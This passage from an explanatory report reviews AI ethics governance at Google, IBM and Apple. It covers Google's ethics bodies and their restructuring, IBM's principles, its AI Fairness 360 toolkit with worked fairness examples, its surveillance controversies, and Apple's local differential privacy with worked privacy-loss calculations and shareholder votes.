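People + AI Research (PAIR), which Google founded in 2017, outlasted both the advisory council and the turmoil in the Ethical AI team. Its researchers build software such as the What-If Tool and leave the decisions to product teams. PAIR probably lasted because its job was to improve Google's products, work that seldom required them to oppose a product altogether.

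The Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects under the AI Principles, had more influence over products. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the team stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis programs that people could have used to make deepfakes. Every project had to pass a privacy review, but most product teams did not have to consult the Responsible Innovation team, so a product could reach the public without the team checking it against the principles.

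Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division in 2022. It said this created "more centralized governance", but some team members feared it would bias their work. By early 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, according to an article summarized by OODA Loop. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

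### Secrecy, power and tenure

| Body | Secrecy | Power to decide | Security of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board | Secret members and discussions | Reportedly, legal control of any future AGI | Reportedly rests on a contract; present status unknown |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | Public leaders and fellows | None over products | Depended on DeepMind's management |
| Advisory council of 2019 | Public members; Google planned a summary report | None | Due to serve through 2019; Google ended it after nine days |
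| Ethical AI team | Public research, after internal review | None over products | Google ended both leaders' employment within three months |

Only the DeepMind board had power to decide anything, and the public did not know who sat on it. This pattern makes sense for a company, which can ignore public advisers who have no power and tolerate powerful insiders if they keep quiet. Giving a public critic the right to stop a product is much riskier. A company can give such a body binding powers, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which Schuett notes makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. But those decisions concern what users post, not which products Meta builds.

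Publicity gave the members of these bodies little protection. The council's members were well known in their fields, and Gebru's departure made international news, but Google could still end their roles at will. The contract behind the DeepMind board may have offered more security, because Google could not simply have cancelled it, but nobody outside the companies can check this without seeing the text.

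In 2019, Google ended the advisory council three days after the open letter from staff, but in 2020 a much larger protest did not get Gebru her job back. Cancelling the council, which had never met, caused Google some embarrassment but did not reduce its authority. Reinstating Gebru would have meant admitting that senior managers had been wrong about a paper on a technology Google was developing.

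### Who reviews these questions in 2026?

The main ethics body at Google DeepMind is its internal Responsibility and Safety Council. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) described the council's work as monitoring new risks across the company's teams and reviewing ethics and safety assessments. Schuett reports that a similar body at DeepMind, the Institutional Review Committee, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

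Two other bodies share the work. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) assigns the approval of new models for release to DeepMind's Launch Review forum. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes recommendations about AGI's long-term benefits and risks. Alphabet's directors can oversee Google's managers, but their duty is to the company, so they are no substitute for independent critics. In April 2026, DeepMind also updated its written rules for severe risks from its most capable models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, judges the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

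Many of the people who study these risks left DeepMind in a reorganisation planned for early September 2026. Google decided to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team's tasks included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. Walker headed global affairs when he announced the 2019 council.

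Some members feared losing access to Gemini's developers, and with it the knowledge they needed to ask the right questions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, and that Google refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them make its models safe.

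Two years earlier, Google had made a move in the other direction, announcing in *Building for our AI future* that its responsible AI teams would move from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The same argument for access to developers applies to the team that left in 2026, though the people may have been different. That team's new colleagues are also responsible for defending Google's interests to governments, which could make it harder for the team to report a risk that would invite regulation.

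When DeepMind's British employees sought union recognition in May 2026, they also demanded an independent ethics oversight body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, Fortune (2026) reported. DeepMind rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to continue discussions through ACAS, a British conciliation service, according to *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* by CWU, one of the two unions. In August a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the process was still at an early stage.

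## What did IBM's principles and fairness tools do?

IBM's principles mostly concern how it treats the businesses and governments that buy its technology. Unlike Google, IBM did not publish a list of applications it would refuse to build. It released free tools for measuring bias and set up an internal ethics board. IBM was also selling surveillance software to police, so its conduct can be compared with its aims.

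### Principles for business customers

Ginni Rometty presented the first version of IBM's principles in Davos on 17 January 2017. SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017) noted that her attempt to restore the company's growth centred on AI, which IBM called cognitive computing.

IBM (2017) set out its principles under three headings. Under "purpose", it said that its AI would augment human intelligence and remain under human control. Under "transparency", it promised to make clear when and why its products used AI, and the main sources of data and expertise behind their conclusions. Under "skills", it promised to help students and workers learn to use the new systems.

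IBM followed with its Principles for Trust and Transparency in May 2018: AI exists to augment human intelligence, data and insights belong to their creator, and new technology must be transparent and explainable. IBM moved skills under the first principle and made data ownership, previously one item under transparency, a separate principle. It also addressed explainability and bias, which it had left out in 2017. IBM said that people should be able to learn how a system reached its recommendation, and it promised to test continually for bias, which it said could "never be fully eliminated."

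In the detailed commitments, "creator" nearly always means IBM's client, so the word is slightly misleading. If a hospital stores patients' records on IBM's cloud, IBM may use them only with the hospital's agreement and for purposes set out in the contract. This protects the hospital against IBM but gives the patients no new rights against either. IBM also said it did not build "backdoors" into its products for governments, and that it would challenge government orders forbidding it to tell a client about a request for data.

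These commitments suited IBM's business. In its corporate responsibility report for 2017, IBM said that 95% of Fortune 500 companies relied on it to handle their data. A bank that trains an IBM system on its loan records wants to know that its competitors won't benefit from those records, and it needs explanations because customers and regulators may ask why it refused a loan. IBM invited all companies to adopt its principles, but a strict rule on data ownership would have cost Google and Facebook far more than IBM, because they earn most of their money from advertising that draws on what they know about their users.

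IBM also used the document to oppose taxes on automation and laws that require companies to keep data in a particular country. But the document did not name any customer or use of AI that IBM would turn down. IBM could sell software to a police force for finding people by skin colour without clearly breaking any of the three principles, as long as it was open about how the software worked.

### AI Fairness 360

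In September 2018 IBM's researchers released AI Fairness 360, a free code library for finding and reducing bias. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues wrote in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) that they wanted to bring methods from fairness research into industry, where developers had little guidance on which to use. Several earlier toolkits could only detect bias, while the first version of IBM's had 71 metrics for detecting it and nine methods for reducing it.

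A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a system treats two groups of people. The researchers used four in their own tests:

- **Statistical parity difference** is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes, such as loans or job offers, minus the other group's rate. Zero means that the rates are equal.
- **Disparate impact** is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's. One means that they are equal.
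- **Equal opportunity difference** covers only people who, according to the data, merit the favourable outcome. It is the gap between the shares of each group whom the system correctly approves.
- **Average odds difference** is the average of that gap and the gap in wrongful approvals.

A developer can calculate statistical parity and disparate impact from past decisions alone, before training a model. The other two metrics need a model's predictions and a record of the right answers.

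The nine methods for reducing bias work at three stages. Before training, a developer can change the data, for instance by giving some records more weight than others. During training, a developer can change what the model learns. In adversarial debiasing, one model predicts the outcome, and a second predicts each person's group from the first model's output. The first is trained to be accurate while making the second inaccurate. After training, a developer can change only the model's decisions. One such method takes the applicants close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and accepts those from the disadvantaged group and rejects those from the other. A company that cannot retrain a model it has bought has to use a method of this last kind.

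### A worked example

Reweighing, one of the methods used before training, is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a company has records of 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. It accepted 15 from group A (30%) and 25 from group B (50%), so the disparate impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Under a common rule of thumb from American hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so these records fail.

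Reweighing compares how often each combination of group and outcome would occur if the two were unrelated with how often it does occur. The weight is

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

where P is the share of all 100 records. Half the applicants are in group A and the company accepted 40% of everyone, so if group made no difference, accepted members of group A would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They make up 15%, so each gets a weight of 0.20/0.15 = 1.33.

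| Group and outcome | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 15 | 1.33 | 20 |
| A, rejected | 35 | 0.86 | 30 |
| B, accepted | 25 | 0.80 | 20 |
| B, rejected | 25 | 1.20 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted acceptance rate of 40% (20/50), so the ratio is 1. Bellamy and colleagues give a real example from American census data, where the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000. In records set aside for testing, women's rate was 20 percentage points below men's, and reweighing cut the gap to about one point.

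The weights remove the statistical link between group and outcome from the data. A model trained on the weighted records is therefore less likely to penalize applicants for belonging to group A, or for traits that correlate with membership, which is useful if the link came from prejudice.

But reweighing does not correct any past decision. The 35 rejected members of group A are still rejected in the data, and nobody has checked which of them the company should have accepted. The 15 accepted members now have more influence on the model, so if the company chose them badly, the company's mistakes will affect the model more. The weights also cannot represent people who never applied because they expected to be refused. Equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal rates in the finished model's decisions, since applicants in the two groups may differ in education, address and other details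 that the model uses.

### When the metrics disagree

Improving one fairness metric can make another worse, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Suppose a lender knows exactly who will repay a loan, and that 20 of the 50 applicants in group A and 30 of the 50 in group B would do so. If it lends to exactly those people, it approves every reliable borrower in both groups, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. But it approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.67, which fails the 0.8 test. The lender could raise the ratio to 1 by approving half of each group, but it would have to lend to five people in group A who won't repay and refuse five in group B who would. Reliable borrowers would then have an 83% chance of a loan in group B, compared with 100% in group A.

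Software cannot decide which result is fairer. If group A's members repay less often because employers discriminate against them, the lender might have a reason to favour equal rates, although loans that people cannot repay may also harm them. Bellamy and colleagues offered so many metrics partly because they accepted that no single one suits every situation. They also wrote that the toolkit deals with how a society distributes benefits, which is only part of fairness. It does not cover compensation for people already harmed, for example.

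Choosing among so many metrics is difficult. In early designs for the toolkit's online demonstration, users picked a dataset, one or two characteristics such as race or sex, and one metric from a list of up to five. This overwhelmed even people who knew AI well, and the designers reduced the first step to choosing one of three datasets.

The researchers tested the nine methods on census, credit and COMPAS records, each on 25 random splits of the data. In their detailed example, which used race in the census data, reweighing improved fairness without much loss of accuracy, while the method that changes decisions near the cut-off improved fairness considerably but made the model much less accurate. Two other methods applied after training had little effect. Results on COMPAS were more mixed, and those on the credit data, which had only 1,000 records, varied widely between splits. A developer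 would therefore have to test several methods on the company's own data before relying on one.

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that researchers often praise AI Fairness 360 for its breadth and depth. Such praise is weaker evidence of the toolkit's effect than a product that a company changed after using it. Those changes are hard to count because anyone can download the code without telling IBM how they used it.

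### FactSheets

IBM's researchers also proposed a standard way to describe an AI service to its buyers. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) modelled it on the declarations that suppliers in industries such as telecommunications write to show that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet would cover a service's purpose, which data its developers used, how they tested it, whether they checked it for bias and how it copes with deliberate attacks. Suppliers could add test results later but not remove old ones. The researchers completed two samples, both for fictional services.

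FactSheets suit a company whose customers build their own products from its software. Buyers often know less about machine learning than sellers do. Arnold and colleagues compared a FactSheet to a nutrition label. They expected suppliers to adopt FactSheets voluntarily because doing so would win them customers, and thought that certification by outside laboratories would probably follow only for the riskiest uses. They also warned against applying a fairness threshold such as the 80% rule without regard to context.

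FactSheets have a weakness that the researchers partly recognised. They wrote that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they might pick ones that make a service look good. They proposed specifications precise enough for customers to repeat the tests, which would avoid the "onerous requirement" of outside testing. No such specifications existed in 2018, and a supplier could still withhold details for competitive reasons. IBM's top score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that it later took documentation seriously.

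### The MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab

IBM's largest publicly announced commitment in these years was to the MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab. In September 2017 the company promised the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $240 million over ten years, more than four times what the Partnership on AI spent in its first eight years. Scientists from both institutions work there on new algorithms, hardware for AI, uses of AI in industries such as health care, and ways to spread AI's economic benefits.

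Only part of that agenda is ethics, so only part of the $240 million counts as ethics funding. Academics help choose and carry out the laboratory's research, but the laboratory has no authority over IBM's products.

### The AI Ethics Board

IBM's AI Ethics Board grew out of a group of 40 colleagues whom Francesca Rossi gathered after she joined the company in 2015, according to Fortune (2021). The board received its mandate in 2019. In a report marking the board's fifth anniversary, IBM (2024) described its mission as "governance and decision-making", a stronger role than the advisory one in earlier descriptions.

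Each business unit has an "AI Ethics Focal Point", an employee who is the first to review proposed uses of AI. The review covers the data behind the system, who will use it and where, and whether someone could use it for a harmful purpose that IBM did not intend. The focal point can deal with a problem directly or send the case to the board. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board.

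This arrangement puts ethical review much closer to sales than Google's outside advisory council would have. It also keeps the whole process inside IBM, and every board member quoted in the anniversary report works for the company. IBM reports that it had trained more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics by the end of 2023 and had catalogued over 60 AI risks. It does not say how many projects the board has changed or stopped, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the board is.

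### Police cameras in New York

In September 2018, the month IBM released AI Fairness 360, reporters revealed how the company had developed software for searching police video. Type Investigations' *IBM used NYPD surveillance footage to develop technology* (2018), reported with The Intercept, drew on confidential company documents and interviews with former staff. IBM had joined a surveillance project for the New York City Police Department (NYPD) as a subcontractor in 2007. By 2012 it was using footage of thousands of New Yorkers, without their knowledge, to improve software that could search for people by age, sex, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone.

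The NYPD said it had tested the software on fewer than 50 cameras, told its officers not to use the skin tone search, and ended the programme in 2016. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher who worked on the project, called this account misleading. He said IBM would not have explored the feature if the police had said they didn't want it, because "no company is going to spend money where there's not customer interest."

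Most of this work came before IBM had published any AI principles, so it did not break them. The later product, Intelligent Video Analytics 2.0, is more awkward for the company. IBM released it in 2017, the year of Rometty's announcement, and it let users search footage for people whom the software had labelled "Asian", "Black" or "White". The NYPD said it had rejected an upgraded version because of the ethnicity search.

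Such software has a legitimate use, since witnesses often describe a suspect's appearance. Police at California State University, Northridge, said it had helped them find two suspects in a sexual assault case. But a search for a vague description could return many innocent people of one race, and officers could then stop some of them. Defendants might never learn that police had used the software to find them.

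When reporters asked about racial profiling, IBM did not answer the question. It said it had been one of the first companies to adopt principles for trust and transparency, and would soon publish a million annotated images to help make face analysis more accurate for everyone. This is the clearest case of IBM using its ethics work to respond to criticism of a product. Better accuracy would not have met the objection, because software that labels ethnicity more reliably is also more effective for profiling.

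In March 2019 the same reporter, George Joseph, revealed that IBM had sold video analysis software to Davao City in the Philippines in 2012. Human Rights Watch had already found evidence that local police appeared to be complicit in death squads. IBM would not say whether it had examined the human rights risks before the sale. On 23 April it withdrew the product "from marketing", according to Type Investigations' *IBM withdraws video analytics surveillance product following media scrutiny* (2019). IBM gave no reason for the decision, which the trade publication IPVM attributed to press scrutiny and poor sales.

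### A million faces from Flickr

In January 2019, IBM released the images it had promised as Diversity in Faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had criticised IBM's face-analysis software, among others, the previous year, but the company had improved it before the release. Biometric Update's *IBM launches public data set to further research into diversity* reports that Buolamwini described a striking improvement in the software's results for darker-skinned women. She took this as proof that companies could fix the problem if they made it a priority.

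IBM wanted the dataset to help other researchers do the same. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) pointed out that lighter-skinned people made up more than 80% of the faces in six of eight well-known collections. They started from 100 million items posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and kept only pictures that were still online under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse. Software then found the faces, discarded small or turned ones, and took ten kinds of measurements of the roughly one million that remained, including symmetry, skin colour and the distances between facial features.

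IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset was less balanced than its name suggests. Merler and colleagues did not select faces for variety, so the dataset reflected the make-up of Flickr's users. They estimated age with an existing model that they admitted was "not likely to be fair". They aimed to find better ways of measuring diversity and presented the dataset as a beginning.

Consent was a more serious problem. In March, NBC News reported that many photographers had no idea IBM had used their pictures. A Creative Commons licence covers the photographer's copyright but not the consent of the people in the picture. IBM said the project was for research, not commercial use, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), and it offered to remove pictures at a photographer's request. But photographers had to send IBM a link to each picture and had no easy way to find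 out which ones it had used, according to NBC's reporter, quoted in Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*.

The episode shows how narrow IBM's second principle was. The photographers had created the data, but they were not clients, so none of the detailed commitments applied to them. The company's aims also conflicted. To make face recognition accurate for under-represented groups, researchers need many images of people from those groups, but collecting the images without permission reduces those people's privacy. Asking for consent would have been slower and more expensive, but it was possible, at least for a smaller collection.

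In 2020 Illinois residents whose pictures were in the dataset sued IBM under a state law on biometric data (body measurements that can identify someone). IBM argued that the law did not cover photographs. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. The two sides later agreed to end the case, as Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports, so no court decided whether IBM had broken the law. The residents also sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google for allegedly using the dataset, which shows how little control IBM had over the images after sharing them.

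### Leaving facial recognition

On 8 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He said IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other companies' products, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of human rights. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called the withdrawal the boldest move of its kind by a large technology firm.

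IBM told Quartz, for *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020), that it had been withdrawing facial recognition from existing clients for months. It said it had stopped researching, developing and selling the technology "to any client", and did not use it internally. It would continue to make software that recognises objects, such as crops.

IBM had withdrawn a whole product line, which is better evidence of restraint than any of its principles or tools. The months of preparation suggest that the decision was not a sudden reaction to the protests, although IBM chose to announce it at their height. It is less certain how much the company gave up, because its video analysis product had reportedly sold badly.

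Critics say IBM has since broken its promise. In August 2023 The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million (about $70 million) contract with Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. IBM was to build a platform for matching fingerprints and, later, photographs of faces. Amnesty International argued that comparing one face with a large database was incompatible with human rights law and that IBM should keep its promise.

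IBM replied that it still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the British system was not for mass surveillance. The system would help officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. It could not process video, so police could not use it to pick faces out of a crowd.

The reply is consistent with Krishna's letter, because a system built for one ministry is not a general-purpose product. It is much harder to reconcile with what IBM told Quartz, since the Home Office is clearly a client. The technical limit matters, because searching a database for a suspect's photograph is less intrusive than scanning everyone on a street. But anyone the system wrongly matches could still face arrest or an immigration investigation. IBM kept its promise, but the promise was narrower than many people thought, and IBM did little to correct them until reporters asked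 about the contract.

### The toolkit and the board in 2026

In 2020 IBM gave AI Fairness 360 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, along with toolkits for explaining AI systems and defending them against attack. This should make the code less dependent on IBM's budget. In July 2026 IBM still listed AI Fairness 360 among the technologies it uses to apply its principles.

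The AI Ethics Board also survives, now as the Responsible Technology Board, which covers other new technologies, such as quantum computing, as well as AI. Rossi and Betsy Greytok co-chair it. They compare governance to the brakes on a car, which they say are there to give the company "the ability to drive faster", not to stop it. A board that sees its work this way may get more cooperation from sales staff than one that expects to say no, but it may also be slower to refuse a profitable contract.

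IBM has also reworded its principles. In the version on the board's page, it has replaced the statement that data belong to their creator with "responsible data governance", and the requirement that technology be explainable with a statement that it should be "open and transparent". The new data principle could cover people like the Flickr photographers, whom the detailed commitments left out, but it is vaguer than a promise about ownership. IBM was still publishing the older text on another page in May 2026, so its clients can continue to cite it.

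IBM has turned some of this work into a product, watsonx.governance, which helps companies monitor their AI systems and includes the board's catalogue of risks. Sales give IBM a financial reason to keep developing governance tools. But customers are likely to want help complying with the law, and less likely to pay for research into harms that no law covers.

IBM gave developers 71 ways to measure bias. But according to Quartr's *IBM (IBM) Proxy Filing summary* (2026), its directors recommended before the April 2026 annual meeting that shareholders vote against a proposal for a report on AI bias. Company boards oppose most shareholder proposals, so the recommendation alone does not show that IBM had anything to hide.

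## What did Apple contribute?

Apple did far less in public than IBM or Google. It does not appear to have published AI principles, announced an AI ethics board or offered grants for research on AI ethics by the end of 2019. It could have had a board without telling anyone, as DeepMind did. In 2024 investors were still asking the company to disclose any ethical guidelines it had for AI. Apple's visible contributions were membership of the Partnership on AI (PAI), whose board an Apple employee later chaired, and methods of learning from customers' data without identifying the customers.

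### Secrecy about research

Until late 2016, Apple did not let its AI researchers publish their findings. Those who went to conferences presented no papers and did not mention their employer unless asked, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015). New recruits could not announce their jobs on LinkedIn. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the strongest researchers did not want to work in a closed environment.

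Recruitment was also Apple's stated reason for changing the rule. Russ Salakhutdinov, whom Apple had hired from Carnegie Mellon University as its director of AI research, told a conference in Barcelona in December 2016 that his staff could now publish. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that he wanted to attract and keep talent. The first paper, on training image-recognition software with computer-generated pictures, came out within weeks. Reisinger (2016) pointed out in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* that Apple did not explain how it chose which findings to release.

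In July 2017 Apple launched the Machine Learning Journal, a website about its research. The first article was a rewritten version of an earlier paper by Apple researchers, with their names removed (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Just Got More Public About Its Artificial Intelligence Plans*). By December the site had seven entries, mostly about product features such as Siri and handwriting recognition. BuzzFeed News (2017) found only four papers by Apple researchers in a public archive where Facebook had posted 125 in 2016 alone. Google counted 203 AI papers of its own for that year, and Microsoft counted 847. One of Apple's few papers won a best paper award at a leading computer vision conference.

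Secrecy matters for ethics because it keeps outsiders and most employees from criticising systems they don't know about. A former Apple engineer told BuzzFeed News that in a team of ten, five people might know about a project while the other five did not. Google's staff could organise against Project Maven only because they had found out about it. A similar protest would have been harder to start at Apple, so the lack of one is weak evidence that its employees were content.

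### Privacy as the main concern

When Apple joined PAI, Tom Gruber, its representative on the board, named only one specific concern, consumers' privacy and security. An Apple spokesperson told TechNewsWorld in *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* that the company had also commented on PAI's tenets before the launch.

In a speech to data protection regulators in Brussels in October 2018, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said that AI must respect human values, including privacy, and that building it from huge personal profiles was "laziness, not efficiency". He also called for a comprehensive privacy law in the United States.

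The position suited Apple, which earns most of its money from devices rather than from advertising, as Google and Facebook do. But machine learning generally improves with more data, and Chris Nicholson, who ran the AI start-up Skymind, told BuzzFeed News that Apple's AI was "hobbled by the way they handle information". Apple replied that having the right data mattered more than having the most data.

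### How local differential privacy works

Apple's best-known technical answer to this problem was local differential privacy, introduced in 2016 with iOS 10 and macOS Sierra. The device adds random errors to data before sending it, so Apple never receives the true version. The errors largely cancel out over many users, so Apple can estimate how common a behavior is without knowing who does it.

Suppose Apple wants to know how many users have some trait. Each phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. If 20% of users have the trait, the share of phones answering yes is

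0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.35

Apple knows that 25% would answer yes if nobody had the trait, and that the share would rise to 75% if everybody did. It therefore subtracts 0.25 and divides by the difference of 0.5:

(0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20

This recovers the true figure, apart from a chance error that is typically about 10 percentage points with 100 phones but only 0.1 points with a million. The method therefore suits a company with a very large number of customers.

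A single answer reveals little. A phone whose owner has the trait is three times as likely to answer yes as one whose owner does not (0.75/0.25). A yes therefore raises the chance that the owner has the trait from 20% to about 43%, so the owner can still deny it.

The privacy loss, written ε, measures this limit. A method has a privacy loss of ε if no message is more than e^ε times as likely from one person as from another, whatever their true data. Here the ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A lower ε requires more random errors, which improve privacy but make the statistics less accurate.

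Privacy losses add up when a phone reports more than once. If it answered the same question twice with fresh random errors, two yeses would raise the chance that the true answer is yes to 69%, and a third would raise it to 87%. A small loss per report therefore protects people only if the number of reports is also limited.

*Learning with Privacy at Scale*, an article Apple published in December 2017, describes how the company counts emoji use. The phone encodes an emoji as a row of 1,024 bits, with one 1 and the rest 0s, then flips each bit with a probability of about 12%. The row that reaches Apple therefore has roughly 120 false 1s. By averaging rows from many phones, Apple can estimate how popular each emoji is, and it uses the results to improve the keyboard's suggestions. It used related methods to find websites that drained batteries and to discover new slang.

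### The privacy loss that Apple allowed

At launch, Apple advertised differential privacy but did not publish ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked it out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. They decompiled the Mac software, read its configuration files, and watched what it recorded and sent when they typed emoji and unfamiliar words.

"Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12" (2017) found that each report a Mac sent to Apple had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, which is within the usual academic range. The total loss was much higher because the software allowed several reports a day.

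| Type of data | Loss per report | Reports allowed per day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links to content inside apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints in the Notes app | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The Mac did not yet collect the links, so its actual maximum was 6 a day. On iOS 10.1.1, which allowed only one new word a day, the maximum was 14. The allowance grew every day and unused amounts carried over, so a device's lifetime total had no limit. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues saw the daily maximum rise by at least 29.

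A loss of 16 corresponds to a ratio of almost nine million, compared with 3 in the single-question example. That is a worst case, in which somebody links all of one person's reports and every report bears on the same secret. Still, Tang and colleagues considered 16 a day far above what researchers commonly find reasonable. They praised Apple for using the technique at all and for making it hard to tamper with, but wanted the company to publish the figures and let users set their own limits.

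Apple disputed much of this, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*. The company objected that the researchers had added up the losses for different types of data, as if someone could combine the reports. It also said it did not keep IP addresses, which can identify a device's internet connection, that it limited how long it stored the data, and that users had to opt in.

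Apple's reply is a reasonable description of the practical risk. If Apple really discards everything that links one report to another, nobody can combine the evidence about a single person. But local differential privacy is attractive because users do not have to trust the company receiving their data. Apple's defence depends on its servers deleting the linking information, so users must rely on the company's promise instead of a mathematical guarantee.

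Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 3* similarly concluded that even malicious Apple employees would find it nearly impossible to learn much about an individual, but that the system fell short by the measure Apple had chosen to advertise. Google had handled disclosure better, publishing its method before using it in Chrome and making the code public. Google's privacy limits were permanent, but Chrome gave each of 135 measurements its own limit, even when two of them revealed almost the same thing. Apple had avoided that mistake by grouping related data.

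Apple later published more of its figures, so users could check its terms, but the terms had become weaker on both privacy loss and data retention. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* gives a loss of 4 for each emoji report, four times what Tang and colleagues had found on the Mac. *Differential Privacy*, Apple's technical overview, lists the loss and the daily limit for most features. Adding these up as the researchers did gives a total loss of 38 a day, more than double the total they had criticised. Apple also lengthened the time it may keep the data, from a maximum of three months, as Access Now reported in 2017, to 18 months in the later overview.

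### Shareholders ask for AI guidelines

Investors pressed Apple for a broader policy on AI. In 2023 a fund linked to the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, proposed that Apple report on how it used AI in its business and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The fund was concerned about job losses, customers' privacy and biased decisions affecting employees.

Apple tried to keep the proposal off the ballot. According to Governance Intelligence, it argued that the subject was part of its ordinary business and that the proposal would micromanage the company. On 3 January, the American securities regulator, the SEC (2024), rejected Apple's request to exclude the proposal. Apple (2024) then recommended that shareholders vote against it.

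*Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024) reports that shareholders voted the proposal down on 28 February 2024, after an Apple shop employee presented it and said that he and his colleagues were worried about the company's expansion into AI. The proposal still received 37.5% of the vote. Rathbones, an investment firm that supported it, calls this one of the year's highest results for a proposal on a social issue in its account, *Apple*. Another investor, in reasons published on the website of PRI, a UN-backed investor network, wrote that Apple's existing guidelines did not "specifically refer to the adverse impacts that AI could generate".

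Cook promised at the meeting to say more about generative AI later that year. In June 2024 Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features based on its own models, and published four responsible AI principles with it. Apple said it would build tools to meet users' needs, represent users around the world without perpetuating stereotypes, take precautions against misuse and harm, and protect privacy. As part of the privacy principle, it committed not to train these models on users' private data or their interactions with its products.

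The investors had voted for something close to these principles, but the timing doesn't show that the vote led to them, since Apple had other reasons to reassure people about a major new product. The principles came six years after Google's. They don't list any uses of AI that Apple would refuse or name a body with the power to enforce them. They cover the tools Apple makes, but the union fund had also asked how Apple uses AI to run its business, including in decisions about staff.

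### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Apple faced a second proposal, for a report on how it obtains and uses data for AI. 9to5Mac reported that the board opposed it. Shareholders rejected it on 25 February, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's board gets what it wants at the annual shareholders meeting* (2025).

That year Apple also extended differential privacy to Apple Intelligence, for users who had agreed to share data about their devices. Apple polls randomly selected devices on whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and some send back random answers. MacStories quotes Apple as saying that hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can discover it. This lets Apple learn what people ask its AI features to do without collecting individual requests.

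Apple Intelligence handles some requests on the device and sends more demanding ones to Private Cloud Compute, whose servers are designed so that even Apple's staff cannot see the data processed there. Apple tells customers that "no one else can access your personal data". Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri* argues that this guarantee will mean less as assistants become more useful. An assistant that only summarises messages can keep everything inside the protected system, but one that arranges a dinner has to search the web, send invitations and write to other people, and each step can reveal something about the user.

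Outsiders still have little independent evidence about Apple's AI, which PAI's 2026 review of model providers did not cover.

### Whether privacy engineering counts as AI ethics

Apple's privacy work counts as AI ethics because loss of privacy is one of the harms the field is meant to address. It also had a more direct effect than most of the initiatives at IBM and Google. Apple built its protections into software used by hundreds of millions of people, whereas developers could ignore IBM's AI Fairness 360. Anyone with enough skill could also test Apple's protections, as Tang and colleagues did, but nobody could measure whether Google was following its principle of being "accountable to people".

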